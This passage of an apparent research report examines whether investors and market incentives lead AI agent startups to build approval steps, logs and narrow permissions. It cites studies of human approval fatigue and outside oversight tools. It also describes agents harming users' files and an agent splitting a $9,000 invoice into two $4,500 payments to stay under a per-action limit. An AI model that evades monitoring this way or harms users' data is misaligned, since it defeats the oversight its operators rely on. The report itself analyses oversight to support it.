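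Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, whereas real agent startups have rivals. Tsoy suggests that adding providers would lower their fees but leave safety spending unchanged, as long as customers can't switch too easily. In the simplest version of this extension, customers are assigned to providers at random, so a safer provider wins no extra customers, whereas Nixon expects it would. If customers chose their provider partly for its safety, the model could give a more favorable result.

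*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also assumes that a firm's accident costs keep rising in proportion to its accidents, but a bankrupt startup stops paying. Suppose each firm in the five-firm example bears only a quarter of its accident costs and others bear the rest. Its safety data would then be about 30 percent below the level that would maximize industry profit if the firms bore all the costs. Competition makes up for the missing costs only if the firms bear at least 43 percent of their accident costs. Bankruptcy matters less for the small, frequent errors that the paper covers, such as a single mistaken payment of $4,800. The model leaves out catastrophic accidents, which are the most likely to bankrupt a startup.

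If the customer bears the loss, accidents don't directly reduce the startup's profit. The startup still has a reason to prevent them if the customer knows the risk and pays less for a more dangerous agent. Tsoy finds something similar when a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider. The provider raises its fee to match, and safety spending stays the same. But everyone in the model knows how safe the product is. A customer who can't tell a safe invoice agent from an unsafe one will pay the same for both, and the startup then has no financial reason to prevent losses that fall on the customer.

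The assumption that all firms are alike also overstates how much startups would spend on safety. In an extension with unequal firms, each firm's safety spending depends on how much it sells, because the same data bring more savings when they apply to more sales. With *β* still at ½, a startup that sells a tenth as much as an otherwise similar established rival would choose only about a fifth as much safety data. The main model also assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its competitors out of business, though startups often hope to do this and end up leaving the market themselves. Tsoy notes that without this assumption, a firm might spend just enough to push a rival out, or might leave the market and spend nothing.

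In the model, more safety data never make the product less useful, because Tsoy assumes that training has already struck the right balance between safety and usefulness. But approval steps make a product slower as well as safer. The finance department spends five hours a month approving large invoices, and some customers won't want that trade-off. A log fits the model better because it hardly slows a payment.

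Tsoy's firms have no investors and no deadline for raising money. They spend a dollar on safety whenever it saves them more than a dollar. A startup with 26 weeks of cash left may have to forgo that spending if the savings take three years to arrive, unless its investors will pay more for the shares now because they expect those savings.

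## The view that safety can come later or from another company

A startup that is short of cash can postpone a safety feature or leave it to another company that specializes in such features. Some investors and AI companies defend these choices, arguing that a young company learns more from deploying its product than from setting limits in advance, and that many approval steps protect nobody. A growing number of security companies sell monitoring, permissions and logs for other companies' agents.

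### The argument for speed

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, are probably the best-known advocates of moving fast. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" presents technology as a force for growth and abundance and rejects the pessimism of the public debate, according to the summary of Horowitz and Andreessen's podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). The firm's later writing is more about law. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the biggest threat to technology startups.

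Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law, but a startup can't. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, add that compliance would take resources away from building and selling the product. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, Perault says some companies in the firm's portfolio may not even have a general counsel. The point about size is hard to dispute, since a rule that keeps one employee busy full-time takes up a tenth of a ten-person startup's staff but hardly matters to a company with 10,000 people.

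But Perault is writing about laws on how companies develop AI models, and most agent startups don't develop them. He wants the law to punish harmful uses instead. His precedent is the early internet, when lawmakers regulated websites and browsers but not the technical protocols underneath. Agent startups are like the websites in this comparison. His approach would still hold them accountable for breaking the law, which gives them a reason to build controls early. Many controls can also be built without lawyers. The narrow permission for the invoice agent described earlier took an extra week of engineering per customer.

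The argument about learning applies to agents more directly. Anish Acharya, a partner at the firm, made a version of it in a September 2026 interview, which *a16z合伙人深度访谈* (李) summarizes in Chinese. Acharya thinks founders can rarely tell in advance what will protect their product from competitors, so they should ship quickly, keep improving, and build up data and customer relationships through real use. He means commercial advantage, but similar reasoning could apply to safety features. A founder who sets the approval limit at $5,000 is guessing. After a few thousand invoices, the startup might find that most of the agent's mistakes are duplicate bills under $500, which the approval step never catches.

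To learn this, though, the startup needs a record of what the agent did. The car-trading platform Kavak, one of Acharya's own examples, has an agent that calls in a human when it can't handle a customer's problem. Kavak also records those conversations for later training, so it has both a form of human oversight and a log. Learning through use may justify delaying some fixed limits, but it is also a reason to build the log first.

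Andreessen Horowitz has money at stake in this debate. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) notes that the firm helped launch a $100 million political action committee. Johnston also criticizes 18 of the firm's investments and says that many of the companies knowingly broke the rules. He picked the most notorious investments, so the list can't show whether the firm's portfolio is worse than other investors'.

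### How people approve agent actions

There is more evidence on whether approval steps protect anyone, but much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code and may gain if customers accept fewer approval steps.

Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action by default, but users could turn this off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. It warns that a rule requiring approval of every action would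 add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

The interruptions are weaker evidence of oversight than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked the agent may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions, leaving the more trusting users. And programmers can usually test code before they release it, which an accountant can't do with a payment the bank has already sent.

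Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has more direct evidence. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness on its own, because if one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 99.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, but a large part of the gap between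 them and the automated check would probably remain.

This is strong evidence against constant approval prompts, but Anthropic replaced them with another control, so the results don't support a startup that removes its approval step without replacing it.

People do better when the prompts are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who decided on each action individually, from a plain-language description, blocked about 60 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of those the task required. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the whole simulated day.

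Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules in advance, such as never letting the assistant delete anything. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action. Customers may therefore set very few limits on an agent, which is a problem for a startup that relies on them to do so.

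In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Thirty-six percent did so for connecting to the internet or outside tools, and 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their behavior from memory.

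Poor approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). The paper covered only cases of harm, so it can't show how often prompts prevented harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines rather than growing trust.

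The invoice agent's clerk approves 80 payments a month, or about four per working day, which is much closer to Yan's 18 prompts than to the hundreds a programmer gets. The approval step will probably catch some frauds if the screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and any change of bank account, but it may well be as useless as its critics say if the screen shows only an invoice number.

### Safety as a separate product

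The other argument is division of labor. Few startups build their own payment systems or data centers, so perhaps they don't need to build all their own safety features either.

Specialist companies work at different points around an agent. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a product that runs as a small program beside the agent. It reads the user's prompts, the agent's calls to other software and its access to databases, and works out how each agent normally behaves. *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Pretxt compares each action with the customer's own rules and intercepts violations within milliseconds. Pretxt's founders decided against using a second AI model as the judge because that would be slower, cost more and involve too much guesswork. Zenity (2026) advertises a product that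 can allow, change or block an action before it happens.

Other companies cover a narrower part of the job. AIR Security checks an agent's plugins and connections for excessive permissions (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Dante Security links what an agent does to the employee responsible for it (Orbach, 2026, *Former Imperva executives raise $10 million Seed to secure AI agents*). Straiker finds, tests and protects the agents inside a company (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*). Oasis Security manages the access rights of agents and other software (Ynetnews, *Oasis Security raises $120M Series B*).

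Suppose the invoice startup left out its narrow permission, and the customer put one of these tools between the agent and the bank. The fake $4,800 invoice arrives with a new account number. A tool with the rule "pay only accounts on the supplier list" would block the payment if it could see both the account number and the list. A tool that looks for unusual behavior might also block it, but might block payments to real suppliers that had changed banks.

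Investors have put a good deal of money into these companies in 2026:

| Company | Month | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis Security | March | $120 million | Ynetnews |
| Straiker | June | $64 million | Dina |
| Zenity | August | $125 million | Zenity |
| AIR Security | September | $50 million | Townsend |
| Rein Security | October | $25 million | Wheatley |
| Pretxt | November | $5 million | Wheatley |
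| Dante Security | November | $10 million | Orbach |

These announcements add up to $399 million, but there seems to be no reliable total for the industry. This list is incomplete, AIR's $50 million may cover more than one round, and Oasis also manages access for software other than agents.

Zenity's round was more than three times the size of its previous one, which was $38 million (Zenity, 2024). The company reports that its revenue tripled in each of the past two years. *Rein Security raises $25 million Series A* (Orbach, 2026) reports that Rein's revenue has grown eightfold since January. Neither company gives its revenue in dollars, so Rein's eightfold rise could be from $50,000 to $400,000.

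The funding is still better evidence of demand than the survey of 56 investors, because the investors who provided it risked money on their view. They evidently expect businesses to pay for logs, permissions and a way to block an agent. But that doesn't mean agents come with these features. Some customers may buy a monitoring tool because their agents came without one. Others may have twenty agents from different makers, each with a decent log, and want to see everything in one place. The funding data can't distinguish between these cases.

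These tools could even reduce startups' incentive to build safety features into their agents. If a large customer already has its own monitoring, a startup gains less by offering a log, and its investors have less reason to care whether it offers one.

### What an outside tool can miss

An outside tool can act only on the information it receives. Anthropic, for example, sees the individual actions of agents that other companies build on its models, but it can't reliably link them into sessions. It also can't tell whether a person checks the work afterward or whether a financial trade is real. A security tool inside the customer's systems would have access to more information. But if the invoice startup runs the agent on its own servers, the customer's tool may receive only the payment instruction and not the invoice behind it. The startup would have to share that data or install the tool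 itself.

Even with access, classifying actions is difficult. Yan also built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses an AI model to classify each tool by its name, description and input format, then applies the user's rules. When Yan simulated rules that banned whole categories of action, the program failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. The program was a prototype, and the test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so commercial products may do better.

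Some violations also can't be detected by checking each action on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an agent could split a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500, each under the $5,000 limit. The startup's own code could easily catch this because it can link both payments to the same invoice.

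Small customers may not buy these tools at all. Zenity says most of its customers are very large companies. A plumbing firm that buys an invoice agent probably has nobody to run a separate security product, so it depends on whatever the startup built in. Even among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, only 20 percent logged or audited their agents' actions and 53 percent restricted what the agents could access. The startup could solve this by buying a tool and spreading the cost over all its customers, but then it would be paying for safety early.

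Postponing a permission system can also make it harder to build, because users get used to the old one. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. When Anthropic made its automated check the default, it had to suspend the broadest rules while the check was running, and it gave business customers extra time to prepare. The change shows that a widely used product can adopt a new default late, at least if the company has Anthropic's resources.

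Narrowing access later might not be much harder for the invoice startup. If it connected 13 customers with administrator logins and narrowed each one's access after its Series A, the work could take 13 weeks, the same extra week per customer as limiting access at the start. It would take longer if customers had come to rely on the broad access, or if their IT staff had to approve the connection again.

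Customers would also be at risk until the startup added the permission. Suppose that waiting earns the startup $100,000 in extra sales and adds $30,000 to the eventual cost of the permission, for a net gain of $70,000. If there is a 4 percent chance of a $3.5 million theft before then, the expected loss is $140,000, twice the gain. But a startup whose assets and future business are worth $1 million can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss would be only $40,000 and it would choose to wait.

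## What investors ask for and where the money goes

The invoice startup that delays building its permission system is guessing that investors will reward faster growth more than safer access. Investors publish a lot about what they want to fund, and several ask for agents that do whole jobs. They say less about how quickly an agent should connect to a customer's systems, and rarely mention approval steps or logs.

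### Selling the work instead of the tool

In *Services* (2026), Julien Bek of the venture firm Sequoia starts from a common worry among founders that the next AI model will do what their product does. Bek argues that a startup selling a tool competes with the model, but if it sells the finished work, each better model makes its service faster and cheaper. In Bek's terms, Harvey, which sells software to law firms, was built as a copilot, and Crosby, which sells finished nondisclosure agreements to the companies that need them, is an autopilot.

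Autopilots also have a bigger market. Bek estimates that businesses spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. Outsourced work is the easiest place to start because the business has already accepted that outsiders can do the job, has a budget for it, and is used to paying for a result. It can also switch from a contractor to an autopilot without the reorganization that replacing employees would require. Bek advises startups to begin with outsourced tasks that follow rules, then expand into in-house work that takes more judgment.

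This advice is about selling quickly, which doesn't have to mean connecting quickly to everything a customer owns. For example, an outside bookkeeper already receives invoices through some limited channel, and an agent that replaces the bookkeeper could use the same channel. The startup may need much broader access later, when it takes over work from employees.

Bek holds the professional who uses a copilot responsible for its output but doesn't explain in the essay who is responsible for an autopilot's. A company that buys a contract from Crosby may not have a lawyer to read it. Bek thinks such contracts are standard enough for a buyer to trust the result without much legal knowledge, but a missing clause might go unnoticed until a dispute two years later. If the startup accepts liability for its mistakes, it has more reason to check the work than a copilot company does, at least up to the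 amount it could lose. If the customer bears the risk, there may be no qualified person on either side who has to check the contract.

An autopilot can still rely on people for some of the work. Bek divides work into "intelligence", which means following rules, however complicated, and "judgement", which takes experience and taste. For now, Bek expects AI to do most of the first and leave the second to humans. A startup whose accountant signs off on every set of books would still be selling finished work. Bek is therefore describing a business model, and the agent behind it could be at almost any level of autonomy.

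Selling the work instead of the software also brings in more money to pay for review. Bek's example is a company that spends $10,000 a year on accounting software and $120,000 on an accountant. Suppose a startup charges $60,000 a year for an autopilot that does the accountant's job, and a reviewer checks the books for ten hours a month at $75 an hour. The review costs $9,000 a year, which is 15 percent of what the startup earns from this customer but would be 90 percent of what the software company earns.

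The startup would earn still more without the reviewer, and Bek expects that to become possible as startups collect data on good judgment in their field and their AI learns to exercise it. The essay doesn't discuss logs or approvals, but a startup could hardly collect such data without recording what its agent did and how people corrected it. Investors who agree with Bek therefore have a reason to want a detailed record, even if they see the human reviewer as temporary.

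### What startup programs ask founders to build

The accelerator Y Combinator, which scored zero in Amnesty International's survey, invests $500,000 in every company it accepts, according to UrbanGeekz (2026). It also regularly publishes a list of ideas it would like to fund. The first item on its Summer 2026 list was "AI-native service companies", and the partner Gustaf Alströmer made much the same economic argument for them as Bek. According to VC Cafe's *Requests for Startups* (2026), the targets included insurance brokerage, accounting, tax, audit and healthcare administration. Some of this work requires a license, which could keep a qualified person involved whatever investors prefer. Bek also mentions licensing, but as a barrier that protects a tax startup from competitors.

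Y Combinator's current *Requests for Startups*, for Winter 2027, contains eleven requests. The accelerator doesn't ask for an approval step or a log in any of them, but not all of them favor speed and autonomy.

"The $15-an-Hour Expert", by Brad Flora, asks for companies that hire smart people without credentials and use AI to help them do specialists' work, such as preparing taxes or immigration paperwork. A person is involved in every job, but someone without training in immigration law may not notice when the AI has chosen the wrong form. CRV raised the same problem about reviewers who don't know what to inspect. An autopilot with one experienced lawyer might give the customer better oversight than ten of these workers would.

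Flora's "AI for the Air-Gapped Economy" is the clearest evidence that investors reward more than fast integration. Banks, hospitals and defense contractors want AI that runs inside their own buildings with no internet connection. Flora admits that such products are "slower and harder to sell" but says that this market has the largest budgets and the most defensible companies. Isolation is a form of constrained design, but its main purpose is to prevent data leaks. An isolated agent with broad permissions could still delete a hospital's records.

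Two other requests are more ambiguous. Jon Xu wants startups to help businesses own and improve their AI models, partly by learning from failures in use, which would require recording those failures. In "AI for City Hall", Alströmer asks for AI that checks plans against building codes, matches applications to zoning rules and sends corrections. He calculates how much tax cities would gain if permits took a tenth of the time, but doesn't mention whether an official would still sign the permits.

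The request most relevant to this report comes from speedrun, Andreessen Horowitz's program for young startups. According to VC Cafe's summary, Emily Bennett of speedrun is looking for tools that let one founder do the work of whole teams. Besides making recommendations, these tools would act directly in the founder's bank accounts, inboxes and inventory systems. A colleague, Troy Kirwin, describes an agent for heating and air-conditioning technicians that finds a spare part, negotiates with suppliers and places the order within minutes. The summary doesn't mention spending caps or narrow permissions, which would matter more than approvals because a founder working alone can't review much of what such tools do.

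Some investors do ask for controls. CRV, for example, advises putting ordinary code between the model and live systems. Eze Vidra, who writes VC Cafe, lists infrastructure for trust and permissions among the interests of his fund, Remagine Ventures. Y Combinator's summer list included software for agents, a category that covers agents' identity and permissions. But a fund could back these products without caring whether its other startups use them, and the same is true of the security companies that raised money in 2026.

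These lists probably influence what founders build. Vidra treats them as an indicator and thinks that investors tend to follow one another into a category. Dominguez (2026), in *YC Just Told You What to Build*, writes that smart founders use the list as a roadmap. Hamamoto (2026), in *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, found a cluster of startups that sell to AI agents, which fits the request for agent software. The founders may have followed the list, or the accelerator may have picked startups that already matched it. Y Combinator also tells applicants that they needn't work on any of the requests, which cover only a fraction of what it funds. All these documents are partly advertisements to founders, which may be why they describe markets at length but include so little about how a product should work.

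### How investors say they choose

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2016) is a much larger survey of venture investors in general. It covers 889 investors at 681 firms, who responded between November 2015 and March 2016. (The 2020 journal version counts 885 investors.) The survey went to business school alumni, members of two professional organizations and people in a database of venture deals. Response rates ranged from 37 percent among Chicago alumni to 4 percent in the database. The sample leans toward successful firms and includes 76 percent of the 50 most active ones. Most respondents were partners, so they were describing their own decisions.

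| Factor in choosing a company | Firms that called it important | Firms that called it most important |
|---|---|---|
| Management team | 95% | 47% |
| Business model | 83% | 37% for business model, product, market and industry combined |
| Product | 74% | (included above) |
| Market | 68% | (included above) |
| Industry | 31% | (included above) |
| Fit with the fund | About half | 14% |
| Valuation | About half | Under 3% |
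| Investor's ability to add value | About half | Under 3% |

These factors don't include safety, speed of integration or autonomy. Investors who liked or disliked approval steps could have counted them under "product", or taken them as a sign of a careful team. The survey does suggest that product features are secondary for many investors, especially at an early stage, when the team matters most. A founder with a strong record might raise money with either version of the invoice agent.

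The order in which investors consider factors may matter more than how they rank them. For each investment, a firm considers about 100 companies. It meets the managers of roughly 25, discusses about eight at a partners' meeting and begins formal due diligence on about four. If nobody asks for the agent's log until then, it can affect only the choice among those four, because the firm has already turned down the other 96. Fast growth or an impressive demonstration can help a startup from the first meeting. Investors could therefore favor faster startups without ever comparing safety features.

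Investors seem to have time for the quick check suggested earlier, which uses a fake invoice and a sample log. On average, a deal took 83 days to close, and the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. The check might take two hours, less than 2 percent of the due diligence time. Early-stage and software investors spent less time on each deal, but probably still enough to fit in two hours. Almost half of all respondents also said they often make investment decisions on gut feeling, and 17 percent of early-stage investors used no financial metrics.

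Investors have many chances to influence a product after they invest. Gompers and colleagues found that 87 percent of the investors they surveyed gave their companies strategic guidance, 65 percent gave operational guidance and 69 percent introduced them to customers. They spent an average of 18 hours a week working with companies they had funded. Investors could use that time to press a founder to drop an approval step, or to introduce the founder to a bank that won't buy an agent without that step.

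The answers are more than ten years old and long predate commercial agents built on language models. The recent survey of 56 investors is more relevant to AI but far smaller and less representative. Today's investors may also do less checking before they invest. Gompers and colleagues note that firms in some markets make offers before formal due diligence to secure a deal, and PitchBook-NVCA describes a "scramble" in 2026 to invest in the most popular AI companies.

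### Where the money went in 2026

US startups raised $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $319.2 billion they raised in all of 2025. AI companies received 86 percent of the first-half total in 43 percent of the deals. The median AI startup was worth $83 million before its Series A, compared with $44 million for other startups. PitchBook-NVCA attributes the higher valuations to investors' expectations of fast revenue growth and a large market share. The valuations support the view that investors reward growth, but they don't show whether investors think safety controls slow it down.

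Most of the venture money went to a few companies. Deals totaled $267.2 billion in the first quarter, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1*, and PitchBook-NVCA reports that five companies received $195.6 billion that quarter. Another seven rounds of at least $1 billion brought in $87.2 billion in the second quarter. These twelve rounds made up about 69 percent of US venture money for the half-year. The largest AI rounds went to model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Rounds under $100 million, the size most agent startups would raise, totaled $51.4 billion.

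Venture firms' own fundraising is similarly concentrated. In the first quarter, five firms received 73.1 percent of new limited partner commitments to US venture funds. If those five cared about approval steps, founders would have good reason to take notice, even if hundreds of smaller firms disagreed.

Counts for later in the year differ somewhat. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) puts the worldwide total for the first nine months at $698.3 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives the same total and a US figure. *Global venture funding hits $750B* (Dominguez, 2026), published five days later, gives a higher worldwide total. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the third quarter alone, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in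 third quarter* (2026).

| Area and period in 2026 | Total | AI companies' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, January to June | $412.7 billion | 86% | PitchBook-NVCA |
| US, January to September | $515.8 billion | 82.7% | Dominguez |
| World, January to September | $698.3 billion | – | Kommersant |
| World, January to September | $750 billion | 69% | Dominguez |
| World, July to September | $170.9 billion | – | KPMG, in Financial News |

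International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports a finding by the data firm Crunchbase that AI received almost two-thirds of worldwide funding in the third quarter, close to the 69 percent in the table. The share is higher in the US because the largest model developers are there. The gap of about $52 billion between the two nine-month totals is harder to explain, but much of it could come from how data firms count a few huge rounds. For example, the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in the second quarter included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. A data firm has to decide whether to count that $15 billion again, and in which quarter.

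AI shares then dropped sharply in the fall. It's too early to know how much this has affected startups, because the fourth quarter isn't over. AlleyWatch (2026) counted $1.02 billion raised by New York startups in November. PitchBook-NVCA's second-quarter figure for New York averages $3.9 billion a month, but the two sources may count differently, and one or two giant rounds could explain the gap. AlleyWatch also found that New York startups had already raised $8.92 billion more in 2026 than in all of 2025.

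Investors' comments from the same period are mixed. In *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026), PitchBook analyst Emily Zheng said that most startups still couldn't list on a stock exchange and that AI companies had taken on a lot of debt. *Life after Jensen* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that startups were preparing for a slowdown after a change of leadership at the chipmaker Nvidia, which had put $189 billion into AI during the year. But The Information's *The Party Is Still Going Strong for Private Tech* described private investors as far more confident than Wall Street. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, early-stage investor Cahn (2026) blames the fall on excessive spending on equipment and says that AI itself has never been stronger.

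A funding slowdown could lead startups to build fewer safety features or more. Founders with less cash may postpone anything that doesn't bring in customers, but investors with fewer rivals for each deal would have more time to test the product.

### Why funding totals can't reveal a preference

Funding totals for agent startups depend heavily on which companies are counted. Anthropic sells Claude Code, but most people would call the company a model developer. If AI companies received 43 percent of the money in US rounds under $100 million, the same as their share of all deals, they would have raised about $22 billion in those rounds during the half-year. That would be an upper limit for smaller agent startups, since many AI companies don't sell agents. Adding Anthropic's $65 billion round would raise the total to $87 billion, almost four times as much.

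PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) sorts AI companies into horizontal platforms, vertical applications and autonomous machines, and finds that horizontal platforms receive by far the most money. These categories don't separate agent startups from other AI companies. An agent that books visits for plumbers would presumably be a vertical application. An invoice agent could serve any industry, so it might be grouped with much larger companies that sell no agents.

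Better definitions still wouldn't show whether investors prefer agents without safety features, because an invoice agent with a full log belongs in the same category as one with no log. The size of a round also depends on what a company has to buy. A model developer needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power, and an agent startup that rents its models doesn't, so the difference between their rounds isn't evidence of how investors view approval steps.

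The totals also leave out the startups that investors turned down. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of 50 agent startups, 30 that keep a full log and 20 that don't. If 75 startups with logs and 25 without had asked for money, investors would have funded 40 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, which would look like a preference against logs. If 40 with logs and 60 without had asked, the rates would be 75 percent and 33 percent, and investors would seem to prefer logs. The published total would be $500 million in both cases.

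## What due diligence checks

The questions investors ask before they invest can show whether they would notice a missing log, though funding totals can't show whether they care about one. Several organizations have published frameworks of such questions for AI startups. These frameworks are better evidence of what a conscientious investor might check than of what most investors check, because investors may skip half of a framework they use or ask good questions without having read one.

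### Four frameworks

Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests only in AI, released its Responsible AI for Startups framework in October 2023 with help from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center. *Underwriting Responsible AI* (Morris and Rosenberg) explains that the framework draws on the firm's own due diligence and covers social and ethical effects, legal compliance and technical risk. It is a risk register, in which the investor lists what could go wrong and scores each item for likelihood and severity. *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool* (Hemmadi, 2023) describes it as a spreadsheet in which investors judge for themselves how severe each risk is and how well the startup has dealt with it.

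Suppose an investor rates the likelihood and severity of each of the invoice agent's risks from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two. If the agent can pay any bank account, a fraudulent payment might rate 3 for likelihood and 4 for severity, for a score of 12. Limiting which accounts it can pay might cut the likelihood to 1 and the score to 4. A log would hardly change the score, because it doesn't stop the payment. The investor would notice a missing log only if they listed "nobody can explain a payment" as a separate risk.

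Morris and Rosenberg add that the register can affect the deal, since an investor who finds a gap can make sure the startup has enough money to fix it. But Andre Rojas of the Vector Institute predicted to Hemmadi that startups would use the tool more than venture firms would, and that the firms would write their own versions as "a branding exercise".

Reframe Venture and ImpactVC released their toolkit in late 2025 with Project Liberty Institute and support from the software company Zendesk. According to Project Liberty Institute, its questions vary by sector and by the startup's stage, and investors can add them to their existing checks. The questions cover blind spots, hidden technical and governance problems, and the effects of a startup's choice of suppliers and design. Reframe Venture stresses that the toolkit is a guide to which questions are worth asking, not a form to send to founders.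 An investor could therefore use it properly without asking about the log.

In ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, Paul Fehlinger of Project Liberty Institute says AI due diligence should cover autonomy and oversight, among other subjects. Investors still have to turn these subjects into specific questions, such as one about payments over $5,000. That may be difficult, since only 14 percent of the investors in the toolkit makers' own survey think their firm is good at assessing AI risk.

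In 2023, the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs introduced a set of commitments that investors could sign. Sherry, in *5 Steps Your Business Needs to Take to Build Responsible AI*, reports that signatories agreed to consider the group's protocol during due diligence and to encourage their companies to follow it. The protocol's suggestions included watching for errors, involving people when AI makes decisions, and limiting uses beyond the stated purpose.

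UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed questions about agents. UT Ventures is a network of University of Tennessee alumni and friends who invest in startups from seed to Series A. According to its *For Investors*, members do their own checks and choose their own investments. The framework therefore appears to be only advice.

| Framework | When investors use it | Does it bind anyone? | Approvals, logs and permissions | Source |
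|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI for Startups (Radical Ventures, 2023) | Due diligence and the investment committee's discussion | No | Investors list risks and judge the startup's safeguards | Morris and Rosenberg; Hemmadi |
| Responsible AI commitments (Responsible Innovation Labs, 2023) | Due diligence and after investing | No, signing is voluntary | Involve people in decisions, watch for errors, limit uses | Sherry |
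| Responsible AI toolkit (Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute, 2025) | As part of a fund's existing due diligence | No | Investors choose questions about governance, design and blind spots | Project Liberty Institute |
| AI Company Due Diligence Framework (UT Ventures, 2026) | A 15-minute first call, then a full review | No | Direct questions about all three, but only in the full review | UT Ventures |

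### The Responsible Innovation Labs pledge

Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst, founded Responsible Innovation Labs with two former executives of the payments company Stripe. In the summer of 2023, the organization convened a 20-person working group to write a protocol for AI startups and their investors. Its *Overview* lists among the members employees of Meta, Anthropic and Salesforce, three people from General Catalyst, and the head of Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks. The group wanted the protocol to be a practical guide and an "accountability mechanism".

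The US Commerce Department gave feedback on the draft. A senior official told Axios (*VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*) that voluntary commitments could be a bridge to regulation. Axios also thought some investors hoped to prevent stricter government rules. These aims conflict, but a pledge with no penalties could appeal to both groups.

The commitments may have become looser before the launch. In early October, Confino (2023) reported in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use* that signatories would agree to disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits and make improvements. The version released on November 14 had five general parts: organization-wide commitment, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing and audits, and continuing improvement. Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety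 Principles With Federal Backing* found no clear way to enforce the commitments. Gaurab Bansal, the director of Responsible Innovation Labs, expected founders and investors to hold each other to their promises, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*.

Thirty-five firms signed at the start, including General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and Mayfield. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a former venture capitalist, attended the launch in San Francisco and argued that commitments from the largest AI companies were not enough. Some signatories also had commercial reasons. In *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (Axios, 2023), Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said people would adopt AI widely only if they felt comfortable with it.

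Marc Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not." PYMNTS (2023) reports that some people in the field canceled meetings with signatories, saying that such statements endangered open-source research and helped large companies capture regulation. One chief executive said the signatories made a helpful list of investors to avoid. Other critics doubted that venture investors were qualified to audit AI models.

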